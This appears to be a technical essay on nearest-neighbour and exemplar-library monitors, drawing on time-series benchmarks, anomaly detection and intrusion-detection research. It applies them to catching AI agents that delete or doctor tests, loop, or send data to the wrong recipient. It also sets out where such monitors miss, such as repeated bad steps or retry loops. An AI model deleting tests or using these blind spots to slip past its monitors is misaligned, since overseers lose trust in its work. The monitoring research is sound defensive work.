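Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with unlimited data, copying the nearest neighbour's label has at most twice the error rate of the best possible rule. Suppose that a share $p$ of the cases that look like a given case $x$ are bad and the rest are good. The best possible classifier always guesses the more common label, so it is wrong with probability $r = \min(p, 1-p)$. With unlimited examples, the nearest neighbour is so close to $x$ that it too is bad with probability $p$. Copying its label is wrong when one of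 the two is bad and the other is good, which has probability $2p(1-p) = 2r(1-r)$.

Let $R$ be the average of $r$ over all cases, which is the lowest error any classifier can reach. The average of $r^2$ is never less than $R^2$, so

$$R_{\text{NN}} = \mathbb{E}[2r(1-r)] = 2R - 2\,\mathbb{E}[r^2] \le 2R(1-R)$$

A nearest-neighbour classifier requires no training and simply copies the label of the closest example. If the best possible error is 5%, its error is at most 9.5%. If a perfect classifier exists, its error eventually falls to zero as the number of examples grows.

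The proof assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the stored examples, so it does not cover kinds of failure that the source of the examples never produced. It also does not establish how many examples are enough, and it applies only to distances that satisfy the triangle inequality, which DTW does not. DTW assigns a distance of 0 to a healthy run and a retry loop, and adding more examples would not separate them.

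### What overtook DTW

By 2015, many papers had claimed to beat 1-NN DTW, some on the basis of faulty comparisons. Papers usually cited a DTW error of 17.9% on a dataset of coffee measurements, a figure most new methods easily improved on. *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off* (Bagnall, Bostrom and colleagues, 2016) traced this figure to unnormalised data, and found that DTW makes no errors once the data is normalised. It also describes two groups that ran the same DTW classifier and got accuracies up to 6% apart on some datasets, because one group had rounded its data to six decimal places and the other to eight.

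To get a more reliable answer, they rewrote 18 recent algorithms in a common framework and ran each on 100 random splits of 85 datasets. The benchmarks were Rotation Forest and 1-NN DTW with a tuned window. Only nine of the 18 were significantly more accurate than both, and six did no better than DTW. Some of the significant gains were tiny, such as weighted DTW's average improvement of 0.2 points over DTW.

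COTE was clearly the most accurate algorithm, averaging 8.1 points above DTW, though its inventors helped run the test. It takes a weighted vote among 35 classifiers, 11 of which are nearest-neighbour classifiers that each use a different distance or version of DTW. Those 11 also form a separate method, the Elastic Ensemble, which gained 3.5 points over DTW, compared with 1.9 for move-split-merge distance alone. This is encouraging for a monitor that combines several distances, at least if it combines them by voting instead of letting each one raise its own alarms.

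Middlehurst and colleagues repeated the exercise with 40 classifiers, including DTW, on 30 random splits of 112 datasets. This time, only three of the other 39 classifiers had a lower average accuracy than DTW.

| Method | How it classifies a series | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1-NN DTW | Copies the label of the nearest example | 75.6% |
| Elastic Ensemble | Combines 11 nearest-neighbour classifiers | 81.1% |
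| Proximity Forest | Uses trees that send a series towards the nearest of several examples | 83.7% |
| Shapelet Transform Classifier | Measures distances to selected shapelets | 86.4% |
| ROCKET | Matches the series with thousands of random patterns | 86.8% |
| RDST | Measures distances to random shapelets with gaps | 87.6% |
| MultiROCKET-Hydra | Extends ROCKET and counts the best-matching patterns | 88.4% |
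| HIVE-COTE 2 | Combines shapelets, convolutions, intervals and word counts | 89.1% |

Cover and Hart's bound implies that, with unlimited data, a nearest-neighbour classifier should make at most twice as many errors as any other classifier, since none can have a lower error than $R$. DTW averages 24.4% errors, more than twice HIVE-COTE 2's 10.9%. So DTW exceeds this limit on some of the datasets, either because there are too few examples or because the distance discards something that matters.

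ROCKET is the least intuitive of the winners. It generates short patterns at random, whereas shapelets come from the training data. Each pattern has 7, 9 or 11 numbers, with gaps of varying width between them. ROCKET slides each pattern along the series, an operation called convolution, and records the strongest match and the share of positions where the match is positive. A simple linear classifier then learns which of these measurements separate the classes.

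Bagnall and colleagues attributed COTE's lead to its mix of representations, because the best representation for telling classes apart varies by dataset. The seven most accurate methods in their test were all ensembles. Middlehurst and colleagues say the ROCKET and HIVE-COTE families do well because they detect whether, or how often, a short pattern occurs in a series. They also credit gaps in the patterns, which let a short pattern cover a longer stretch of the series. They found that methods with gaps ranked significantly better than methods without, but warn that the data did not meet the assumptions of their statistical test.

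If the same holds for agent runs, looking for pieces of a run, such as a deleted or repeated test, may work better than comparing whole runs. But as with shapelets, learning which pieces matter requires both good and bad runs.

The newest comparison, *TimEE* (Küken, Hoo and colleagues, 2026), tested a small neural network of the same name on all 128 datasets in the archive. The network was trained on 7 million synthetic tasks and no real series. By average rank, it came first on AUROC and third on accuracy among the methods compared, and the accuracy ranking included 1-NN DTW. TimEE needs no training on a new dataset because it takes the labelled examples as input with the new series and compares them. This makes it closer to a nearest-neighbour classifier than most of DTW's successors are, but it has learned how to compare series instead of using a fixed distance.

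*The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) still describes one-nearest-neighbour classification with dynamic time warping (1-NN DTW) as the standard benchmark for new algorithms.

### Did the rivals get more polish?

*Bake off redux* includes its peer reviews, in which one anonymous reviewer doubted that the field had advanced so far. The reviewer claimed that 99% of papers that classify time series to solve a real problem use simple nearest neighbours, and suggested that the newer algorithms may have overfitted the archive or that the archive may be a poor proxy for real problems. In a second round, the reviewer added that researchers put a lot of work into improving complicated methods but leave 1-NN as it is, although they could let more neighbours vote, smooth the data or use a version of DTW that ignores mismatched beginnings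 and endings.

Bagnall replied that he had not seen this preference for nearest neighbours, and that specialists tend to stick to the methods they know. The reviewer answered that perhaps they stick to what works.

Refining 1-NN DTW would probably close only part of its 13.5-point gap to HIVE-COTE 2. In the 2014 study, tuning the window gained 1.8 points on average, and tuning the number of neighbours gained between 0.2 and 1.3 points for Euclidean distance and DTW. In the 2016 test, COTE beat a version of DTW that already had a tuned window. The Elastic Ensemble and Proximity Forest came from years of work on distance-based classifiers, and the better of them is still 5.4 points behind HIVE-COTE 2. None of these studies tried the reviewer's other two suggestions, so they don't fully answer the objection.

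Middlehurst and colleagues have a better reply on overfitting. On 30 further datasets they assembled, MultiROCKET-Hydra averaged 82.4% and 1-NN DTW 69.9%, a gap nearly as wide as on the other 112. Only 11 of the 30 were completely new to the archive, but MultiROCKET-Hydra was other researchers' work, and it did slightly better than HIVE-COTE 2, which Middlehurst and colleagues developed themselves.

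### Anomaly detection

Simple distance methods are more competitive in anomaly detection than in classification. Classification needs labelled examples of every class, whereas anomaly detection looks for whatever is unusual, often in a single long, unlabelled series. In 2005, Keogh, Lin and Fu defined a discord as the piece of a series farthest from its nearest neighbour elsewhere in the same series. The matrix profile, introduced by Yeh and colleagues in 2016, lists this nearest-neighbour distance for every piece, so the discord is its highest point.

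The same calculation works on the symbols from the earlier examples (R for read, E for edit, T for test, D for delete a test). Take the run R E T R E T R E D R E T, cut it into every piece of three steps, and count mismatches between pieces that do not overlap. The matrix profile is

$$0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0$$

and the three pieces with a distance of 1 are those that contain the deletion. Nobody had to say that deleting a test is bad. But if the agent does R E D twice, each copy has a neighbour at distance 0 and no longer stands out. For the same reason, the method would miss an agent that sends the same failing query forty times.

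In his reply to the reviewer, Bagnall conceded that 1-NN DTW was no longer competitive for classification but said that tools such as the matrix profile have "a huge place" in anomaly detection. *Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (Schmidl, Wenig and Papenbrock, 2022) is consistent with this view. It compared 71 algorithms on 976 series, found no overall winner, and reported that simple methods did almost as well as sophisticated ones.

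Such comparisons depend on the quality of the benchmarks, which Wu and Keogh criticised in a 2021 paper, *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks Are Flawed and Are Creating the Illusion of Progress*. Many of the anomalies were so obvious that one line of code could find them. Some series contained unrealistically many anomalies, and some labels were wrong. In other series, the anomaly tended to come near the end, so a detector that always flagged the last few points would score well. Keogh helped invent discords and the matrix profile, so he had an interest in the argument, but other researchers can check for these flaws in the data. The flaws also weaken evidence in favour of simple methods, because an easy test cannot show which of two detectors is better.

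### What the archive tests

Swelam and colleagues traced all 128 datasets in the classification archive to their sources and judged that 52 have artificial tasks. In one experiment, researchers recorded the airway pressure of bleeding pigs to see whether it could reveal the bleeding early, but the archive's task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced each trace. They found only 38 datasets that pose a real problem about data recorded over time.

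In 41 datasets, the test set is not independent of the training set, and in 17 of these some test series are exact copies of training series. In one dataset on power consumption, 67 of the 180 test series are exact copies. When a copy has the same label as the training series, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels it correctly, because it finds that series at distance 0 and repeats its label. Copies can help other methods too, so the audit casts more doubt on the absolute accuracies than on the ranking of the methods.

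Every series also comes already cut to length, and often aligned with the others. A classifier therefore never has to find where the informative part of a longer recording starts, but a monitor watching an agent at work would have to.

The more serious limit for unseen kinds of failure is that every class in the test sets also appears in training, because both bake offs kept class proportions the same when they drew new splits. A 1-NN classifier trained on traces from 52 pigs would assign a trace from a fifty-third pig to one of those 52.

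## When can a library of known failures catch a new kind?

A library of known failures can usefully catch a new kind only if runs of that kind lie closer to the stored failures than good runs do. Simple geometry limits what a nearest-exemplar monitor can catch. Experiments are needed to tell whether new kinds fall within those limits, and those on images, radio signals and network traffic have had mixed results.

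### How much of an unseen kind the monitor can reach

Let $U$ be an unseen kind of failure and $x$ a random run of that kind. The monitor's recall on $U$ is

$$\text{recall}(U) = P\left(\min_{f \in F} d(x, f) \le r \;\middle|\; x \in U\right)$$

which is the share of the kind that lies inside the balls of radius $r$ around the exemplars. If every run of the kind is farther than $r$ from every exemplar, recall is zero. Adding more exemplars of the known kinds changes nothing unless one of them happens to land near the new kind. The Cover and Hart bound gives no assurance here.

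Raising $r$ widens every ball, so the monitor reaches more of the new kind, but the balls also take in good runs. Take the earlier library of an edited test, an endless search and a deleted folder. Suppose an operator tries it on 20 new runs, with these invented distances to the nearest exemplar:

- five failures of the known kinds: 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.38
- five runs that send data to the wrong recipient, an unseen kind: 0.45, 0.60, 0.65, 0.80, 0.90
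- ten good runs: 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.58, 0.62, 0.66, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95, 0.97

| Threshold $r$ | Recall on known kinds | Recall on the unseen kind | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 60% | 60% |

At $r = 0.7$ the monitor catches most of the misdirected data, but flagging 60% of all runs at random would catch just as many, so the catch rate is not evidence of generalisation (see the last column). The AUROC is 0.98 for the known kinds of failure and 0.48 for misdirected data, the unseen kind, so no choice of $r$ would make this monitor much use against it.

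A library of known failures can catch a new kind only if the new failures are closer to the library than good runs are. This can happen if different kinds of failure share something that good runs lack. For example, an agent that deletes a folder outside its project and an agent that emails a file outside the company both go beyond what their tasks allowed. A distance measure that reflects this might place the two runs close together, but one based on tool names would not.

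The formula depends on where the new failures lie, not on whether anyone has listed their kind. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026), a benchmark, tests these separately. Its main experiments select unfamiliar anomalies by their distance in feature space. Another experiment treats one class of anomaly as known and all others as unknown, regardless of distance.

### When every nearby run is also bad

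Under one condition, closeness to a failure guarantees that a run is bad, whatever its kind. Let $b(x)$ measure how bad a run is, and count a run as bad if $b(x)$ reaches a limit $B$. Suppose that badness changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition:

$$|b(x) - b(y)| \le L \, d(x, y)$$

If an exemplar $f$ exceeds the limit by $m$, so that $b(f) = B + m$, then for any run $x$

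$$b(x) \ge b(f) - L\,d(x, f) = B + m - L\,d(x, f)$$

The right-hand side is at least $B$ whenever $d(x, f) \le m/L$. Every run within $m/L$ of the exemplar is therefore bad too.

Suppose badness runs from 0 to 10, the limit is 5 and $L$ is 10. An exemplar with badness 8 exceeds the limit by 3, so every run within a radius of 0.3 is bad. For a milder exemplar with badness 5.5, the radius is only 0.05. Serious failures therefore justify a larger radius than mild ones, but a single $r$ for the whole library gives every exemplar the same radius.

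Under the guarantee, an alarm inside the radius is correct even if nobody has described that kind of failure. The guarantee doesn't rule out misses, because a new kind of failure may fall outside the radius.

The condition fails or becomes useless when a small change to a run has a large effect on its badness. The healthy run $H$ and the harmful run $N$, in which the agent deleted a test, are one edit apart. If their badness is 0 and 8, then $L$ is at least 8 and the radius around $N$ is at most 3/8, so the guarantee covers only exact copies of $N$. Averaging the steps makes the radius even smaller. One deleted test in a 200-step run moves the average by about 0.007, so $L$ has to be more than 1,100 and the radius is less than 0.003. Under DTW, the healthy run and the retry loop are at distance 0, so if one is good and the other bad, no finite $L$ satisfies the condition.

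The guaranteed radius $m/L$ is always smaller than the distance from the exemplar to the nearest good run, including good runs that nobody has recorded. If a good run lies at distance $\delta$ from an exemplar, badness falls by more than $m$ over that distance, so $L > m/\delta$ and $m/L < \delta$. For the agent that emailed a customer's file to the wrong company, the nearest good run may be the same run with a different address.

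Nobody knows $L$ beforehand, either. Comparing stored runs gives only a lower bound on it, since a new pair of runs may show a steeper change in badness. The condition is probably more useful for choosing a distance, which should grow quickly wherever badness does.

### Runs far from every example

A monitor must also handle runs that resemble nothing it has stored. Suppose it stores both failures and successes, and it receives two such runs. One is 0.70 from the nearest failure and 0.72 from the nearest success, and the other has these distances swapped.

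| Rule | Failure at 0.70, success at 0.72 | Failure at 0.72, success at 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag if the nearest failure is within 0.3 | Pass | Pass |
| Flag if the nearest failure is closer than the nearest success | Flag | Pass |
| Flag if the nearest success is farther than 0.4 | Flag | Flag |

Comparing the nearest failure with the nearest success is one-nearest-neighbour classification with two classes. It works well when a run is close to a known example, but here neither example is much like the run, and a difference of 0.02 decides the outcome. The fixed-threshold rules at least treat the two runs alike.

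Open-set recognition is the field that studies classifiers facing classes absent from their training data. Such a classifier has to recognise the known classes and reject the rest, as Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, explain. The field calls the region far from all known examples open space. Assigning a known class to anything there carries open space risk, which is defined as

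$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S} f(x)\,dx}$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the open space, $S$ is the whole space, and $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier assigns a known class and 0 elsewhere. The risk is the share of the classifier's claimed territory that lies far from any example. A classifier that picks the nearer of failure and success claims the whole space, so its risk is high. A nearest-exemplar monitor with a small $r$ applies the label "failure" cautiously, but it then treats all of open space as good.

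One remedy in the survey is an open-set version of nearest neighbour. It finds the nearest example $t$ and the nearest example $u$ from a different class, and accepts the label of $t$ only if

$$\frac{d(x, t)}{d(x, u)} \le T$$

for some $T$ below 1. Otherwise it reports "unknown". The run at 0.70 and 0.72 has a ratio of 0.97, so any sensible $T$ makes it unknown. If the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, the rule also limits how far a label can reach: $x$ must lie within $T/(1-T)$ times the distance from $t$ to its own nearest example of another class. An exemplar close to good runs gets a small territory and an isolated one gets a large territory, without anyone setting a radius.

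But the earlier run with the doctored test was 0.2 from a stored failure and 0.25 from a good run, a ratio of 0.8. With $T = 0.7$, the rule labels this run "unknown", although the plain monitor catches it as a failure. Geng and colleagues also note that the rule relies on only two examples, so a single odd one can cause a wrong result. Someone must also decide whether "unknown" raises an alarm.

The survey also distinguishes classes that have a description but no examples ("unknown known") from classes that have neither ("unknown unknown"). An LLM judge can use a description of a kind of failure that no agent has yet committed, but a library that stores only runs cannot.

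### When labelled anomalies help, and when they hurt

*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) gives the most direct evidence on whether examples of one kind of anomaly help to detect another. It compares detectors that learn only from normal data with detectors that also learn from labelled anomalies.

Two of the six models use only normal data. Deep SVDD trains a neural network to map normal examples close to one point, then scores a new example by its distance from that point. An autoencoder compresses each example, rebuilds it, and uses the error in the copy as the score. The other four models also use labelled anomalies. Deep SAD and the hypersphere classifier extend Deep SVDD, while the supervised autoencoder and the autoencoding binary classifier extend the autoencoder.

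The three data sets were Fashion-MNIST (70,000 small pictures of clothing), StatLog (satellite images of soil and crops), and 100,000 measurements of radio traffic under normal use and under attack. In the main experiments, the researchers chose one class as normal and another as the labelled anomaly, then tested on each remaining class separately. They set every threshold to allow 5% false alarms.

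Their measure, relative scoring bias, is the difference in recall between two detectors at the same false-alarm rate:

$$\xi(s, s') = \text{recall}(s') - \text{recall}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the detector trained only on normal data and $s'$ is the one also trained on labelled anomalies, so a positive value means the labels helped. The table gives recall when tops are the normal class. The first column of figures is for Deep SVDD, and the other two are for Deep SAD.

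| Test class | No labelled anomalies | Shirts labelled | Sneakers labelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shirt | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Pullover | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Coat | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Dress | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Bag | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Trouser | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Boot | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Sandal | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| Sneaker | 0.55 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Training on labelled shirts helped the detector find pullovers and coats, which look like shirts, but it cut recall on boots from 0.92 to 0.29, a relative scoring bias of −0.63. Training on labelled sneakers raised recall on sandals from 0.30 to 0.99 and barely reduced it for other classes, though it did not help the detector find coats.

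Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the labelled anomalies resemble normal data. Shirts look much like tops, while sneakers do not. Learning to separate two similar classes changes the scores greatly and unevenly. The radio data followed the same pattern. Labelled examples of one narrowband attack, which resembled normal traffic, raised recall on both narrowband attacks from almost nothing to more than 93%, but lowered recall on the two wideband attacks from 99% to 50% and 38%. Labelling a wideband attack instead did no harm, but the detector still missed nearly all the narrowband attacks.

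How much recall fell depended on the model. With shirts labelled, the supervised autoencoder still caught 90% of boots, down from 98%, but its recall on trousers fell from 59% to 7%. More varied labels helped. With shirts and sneakers labelled in equal numbers, Deep SAD caught 95% of boots and 92% of sandals, but only 5% of trousers.

Ye and colleagues also proved how many examples it takes to measure the bias. To estimate it within $\epsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, the number grows in proportion to

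$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2 \epsilon^2} \log \frac{1}{\delta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of anomalies in the sample. Halving the error takes four times as many examples, and so does halving the share of anomalies. The theorem assumes that the sampled anomalies represent the ones the detector will meet, which is exactly what nobody can arrange for an unseen kind.

Adding an exemplar to a nearest-exemplar monitor can lower recall only if the operator holds the false-alarm rate fixed instead of $r$. In the invented example, no good run was within 0.3 of the library. Suppose the operator adds an exemplar that is 0.15 from a good run and still wants no false alarms. Then $r$ has to drop below 0.15 for the whole library, and recall on the five known failures falls from 80% to 20%, unless the new exemplar is near some of them. Giving each exemplar its own radius would avoid this, but the operator would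 have more radii to set.

A detector trained on narrow examples can learn the wrong thing. In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues used coloured handwritten digits, where red digits and the digit one in any colour were normal. A classifier trained on coloured letters as stand-in anomalies reached an AUROC of 0.98, while one trained on real anomalies that were all blue reached only 0.75. The researchers then altered anomalous images to find what would make each classifier accept them as normal. The results suggested that the second classifier had largely learned to treat blue as anomalous.

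This comparison is between broad stand-ins and narrow real examples, so it does not show that using the blue anomalies was worse than using none. Deep SVDD, which used no anomalies, averaged 0.77 over seven versions of the coloured-digit task, so the classifier may have performed about as well without the narrow labels.

### Scattered and clustered anomalies

Whether a few examples can represent the rest depends on how the anomalies are spread out. In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested 30 detection algorithms on 57 data sets and generated four types of artificial anomaly. Local anomalies differ from the data nearest to them. Global anomalies are scattered across the whole range of the data, and dependency anomalies break the usual relations between features. Clustered anomalies form a group away from normal data.

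Among the detectors that used no labels, distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour was the best at detecting global anomalies, by a statistically significant margin. This is encouraging for nearest-neighbour methods but not for failure libraries, because the neighbours come from the whole training set, which is mostly normal data. The method is therefore much closer to measuring distance from success than similarity to known failures.

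Most methods that used labelled anomalies did worse than the best unlabelled method on the local, global and dependency types. They did better on clustered anomalies, where a few examples represent the whole group. This agrees with the ball argument, because one ball may cover a cluster while scattered failures need roughly one ball each.

The comparison somewhat favours the methods that use no labels, because an operator would have to know the type of anomaly to pick the best one for it. On the 57 ordinary data sets, where types are mixed, most semi-supervised methods, which learn from a few labels and a lot of unlabelled data, beat the best label-free method when given labels for just 1% of the anomalies. But Han and colleagues split each data set at random, so the labelled and test anomalies came from the same mixture, and the result is about recognising familiar kinds.

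Labels also help when a failure keeps recurring. When the researchers duplicated the anomalies six times, the median AUROC of the unlabelled methods fell by 16% because the anomalies were no longer rare, while the performance of methods with labels hardly changed.

### Where known kinds did help

Two studies report good detection of unseen anomalies after training on known ones. *Multi-Normal Prototypes Learning for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used records of network traffic with four types of attack: denial of service, reconnaissance, backdoor and analysis. The researchers trained on a few labelled attacks of one type and tested on another, covering all 12 ordered pairs of types.

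The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over the three unseen attack types in each row. This area is roughly the average precision as the threshold loosens. A random detector's score equals the share of attacks in the data, not 0.5. DevNet is an earlier method that learns to give labelled anomalies much higher scores than normal data, and Deep Isolation Forest was the best method without labels.

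| Attack type with labels | Dong and colleagues' method | DevNet | Deep Isolation Forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denial of service | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Backdoor | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Analysis | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Reconnaissance | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| All 12 pairs | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

These large gains are evidence that known failures can help detect unseen kinds. But having labels doesn't guarantee such gains. Deep SAD had the same labels and averaged 0.30, slightly below the best method without labels. DevNet did well with labels for any one of three attack types, but did worse than Deep Isolation Forest when its labels were for reconnaissance. This is probably because the other three attacks resemble each other in this data more than they resemble reconnaissance, although the study did not test this.

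Dong and colleagues' method still worked even when its labelled attacks were reconnaissance. It learns several typical patterns of normal traffic, and its score depends on both the labelled attacks and how closely a new record matches the nearest pattern. It therefore combines a failure library with something like distance from success. Deep SAD assumes that all normal data gathers around a single point, which may be why labels helped it so little.

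Labelling more kinds of anomaly can also help a detector catch new kinds, though it does not help every method. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AnoOnly*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, treating one class as normal and the other nine as anomalous. They labelled anomalies from one, three or five classes and tested on both the labelled classes and the rest. Their method, AnoOnly, gives the labelled anomalies more weight in training. Its AUROC on unseen classes rose from 0.72 with one labelled class to 0.79 with three and 0.80 with five. The AUROC of plain Deep SAD fell from 0.69 to 0.64.

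AnoOnly always did better on the classes it had seen, but the gap narrowed from 22 points to 3. CIFAR-10 has similar classes, such as cars and trucks or cats and dogs, so when five classes are labelled, an unseen class often resembles one of them. The comparison supports using many kinds of example rather than one, but it doesn't test whether examples help at all, because it includes no detector trained on normal data alone.

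### Filling the gaps with artificial failures

Recent theory suggests another way to deal with open space: fill it with synthetic anomalies. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) mathematically analyzes learning from normal data and known anomalies together. Its method adds synthetic anomalies, including in regions where real data is sparse, and trains a classifier to separate normal data from both kinds of anomaly. The paper proves that neural-network classifiers trained this way converge at an optimal rate, which it describes as the first theoretical guarantee for this kind of detection.

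The synthetic anomalies make unfamiliar cases count as bad by default. For agents, this would probably catch the same failures and raise the same false alarms as measuring distance from successful runs.

Artificial failures also cannot fill the space evenly. Dividing each of just ten features into ten intervals produces ten billion cells to cover, and the embeddings that Ayyad and colleagues used have 768 numbers. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-world Machine Learning* that training on stand-in anomalies in general helps, but that no collection can include every possible unknown.

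Modelling normal data thoroughly is expensive for a similar reason. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares how many examples two approaches need to reach an error of $\epsilon$. Estimating the distribution of normal data in $C$ dimensions takes at least on the order of

$$\epsilon^{-C/s}$$

examples, where $s$ measures how smooth the distribution is. Learning a boundary between normal and labelled anomalous data takes at most on the order of

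$$\frac{d_{\text{VC}} + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $d_{\text{VC}}$ measures how flexible the classifier is and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. With ten dimensions, $s = 1$ and an error of 0.1, the estimate for modelling normal data is ten billion examples. For a straight boundary in the same space, with $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 1,400. Both figures leave out constant factors, and the paper offers the comparison as intuition for why labels help so much in practice. The smaller figure holds only if future anomalies come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. For an unseen kind of failure they do not, and collecting more labels of the known kinds does not change that.

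## What did nearest-neighbour monitors of computer programs detect?

Security researchers had to choose between storing bad examples and storing good ones long before there were AI agents to monitor. In intrusion detection, they look for attacks on computers by watching what programs and users do. Misuse detection compares this activity with the signatures of known attacks, while anomaly detection flags departures from normal behaviour. Monitors that stored normal behaviour caught attacks they had never seen, but the programs they watched were far more predictable than most AI agents.

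### The case for each design

Liao and Vemuri (2002), in *Using Text Categorization Techniques for Intrusion Detection*, say that misuse detection recognises known attacks well and does not require anyone to define normal behaviour, but tends to do poorly on novel attacks.

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) chose anomaly detection, which assumes that an intrusion will take an unknown form but will make the system behave differently from usual. They borrowed the idea from the immune system, which can recognise almost any foreign particle, including ones it has never encountered.

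The usual objection to anomaly detection is that normal behaviour is hard to define. Forrest and colleagues say that too narrow a definition causes false alarms, while too broad a definition lets attacks go undetected. Liao and Vemuri say that anomaly detectors raise many false alarms because they cannot tell an authorised user doing something unusual from an intruder.

### Short sequences of system calls

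A program makes a system call when it asks the operating system to do something, such as open a file. Forrest and colleagues monitored these calls because a running program does its damage through them. They studied only privileged programs, which have wide access to the computer but a limited range of behaviour.

Two runs of such a program rarely make exactly the same calls from start to finish, but the order of calls over short stretches is very consistent. The method therefore records in a database which calls come one step, two steps, and so on up to $k$ steps after each call. It then checks every such pair in a new run and counts those missing from the database. A run of $L$ calls has $k(L - (k+1)/2)$ pairs.

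The same method works on the earlier coding runs, where R is reading a file, E editing, T testing and D deleting a test. Suppose $k = 2$ and the only normal run is R E T R E T. The database is then:

| Step | One step later | Two steps later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R | E | T |
| E | T | R |
| T | R | E |

Four of the five pairs in the harmful run R E D T are missing from the database. So are eight of the 11 pairs in the retry loop R E T T T T T, which DTW could not tell from a healthy run. But two of the five pairs are also missing when an honest agent reads two files before editing (R R E T). The database must include enough normal runs to cover harmless variations like this one.

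For the mail program sendmail, Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 messages to exercise as many normal variations as possible. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries. When other programs were compared with sendmail using a window of six calls, between about 5% and 32% of each program's sequences were abnormal. The method also detected several common intrusions involving sendmail and the printing program lpr.

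*Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) compared simple lookup with three other methods: one that used the relative frequencies of sequences, one that learned rules, and a hidden Markov model, which was the most elaborate. A hidden Markov model treats a program as moving between unobserved states, each with its own probabilities of producing different calls. The paper concluded that weaker methods than hidden Markov models were probably sufficient for this problem. According to Liao and Vemuri, the hidden Markov model gave comparable results but took a lot of computation to train, especially on long records.

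### Liao and Vemuri's nearest-neighbour monitor

Forrest's method needs a separate database for each program. Liao and Vemuri used a single library for all programs, borrowing a method for sorting documents by topic. They treated each process (one execution of a program) as a document and its system calls as words. They counted how often each call occurred, ignoring order, then weighted the counts to account for the length of the process and how common each call was in the library.

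The data came from a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which simulated the network of an Air Force base. Four days without attacks provided a library of 606 distinct normal processes, containing 50 different system calls. Each process therefore became a list of 50 numbers. The monitor checked a new process in three steps:

1. If the process contained a system call absent from the library, the monitor flagged it.
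2. If its cosine similarity to any stored process was exactly 1, the monitor passed it.
3. Otherwise, the monitor averaged its similarity to the $k$ nearest stored processes and flagged it unless the average exceeded a threshold.

Cosine similarity is 1 minus the cosine distance defined earlier, so a higher value means two processes are more alike. Because the library held only normal processes, this was a distance-from-success monitor, a design researchers have since tried on AI agents.

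The test used 35 attacks and 5,285 normal processes from a fifth attack-free day. With $k = 10$, the monitor caught 10 of the 35 attacks with no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.72, it caught all 35 and raised 23 false alarms, a rate of 0.44%.

The rule about unknown calls can explain at most 10 of these catches, because it applies at every threshold and any attack it caught would already be among the 10 caught without false alarms. The other 25 attacks used only familiar calls, and the monitor caught them because the mix of calls was unusual. This is good evidence that nearest-neighbour comparison can detect attacks without examples of them.

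The result is still a best case. Liao and Vemuri chose both the threshold and $k$ using the test results, so a monitor with settings fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse. They also counted an attack as caught if the monitor flagged any of its processes, which gave it several chances at many attacks, but they counted false alarms per process. The monitor raised 23 false alarms on one machine in one day.

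Cosine similarity can also mislead, because a few frequent calls can dominate it. In *Intrusion Detection using Text Processing Techniques with a Binary-Weighted Cosine Metric*, Rawat, Gulati and colleagues give an example of a new process that uses eight different calls. It shares three of them with one stored process and six with another, yet its cosine similarity is 0.60 to the first and 0.57 to the second. They multiply the similarity by the number of different calls the two processes share, divided by the number that appear in either. The scores become 0.23 and 0.34, so the second process is now the closer match. They report significantly better results with this measure on the same DARPA data.

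### Adding known attacks to the library

Liao and Vemuri then added 19 processes from known attacks. The new monitor first checked whether a process exactly matched one of these, and compared it with normal processes only if it did not. They tested the monitor on 24 further attacks, using $k = 10$ and a threshold of 0.8.

| Attacks | Caught | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | 16 | 16 |
| Novel | 6 | 8 |

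The monitor also raised 31 false alarms on the same 5,285 normal processes, a rate of 0.59%. Detecting six of eight novel attacks is encouraging, but with so few attacks the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 97%. Some of the eight may also have been new variants of old attacks.

The stored attacks saved computing time but did not help the monitor catch more attacks. Eight of the 22 detected attacks matched a stored one exactly, but the comparison with normal processes would have caught those eight too. However, requiring an exact match amounts to setting the radius of a nearest-exemplar monitor to zero. Liao and Vemuri mention the option of accepting near matches but did not test it, so the experiment does not show whether a wider radius would have caught novel attacks.

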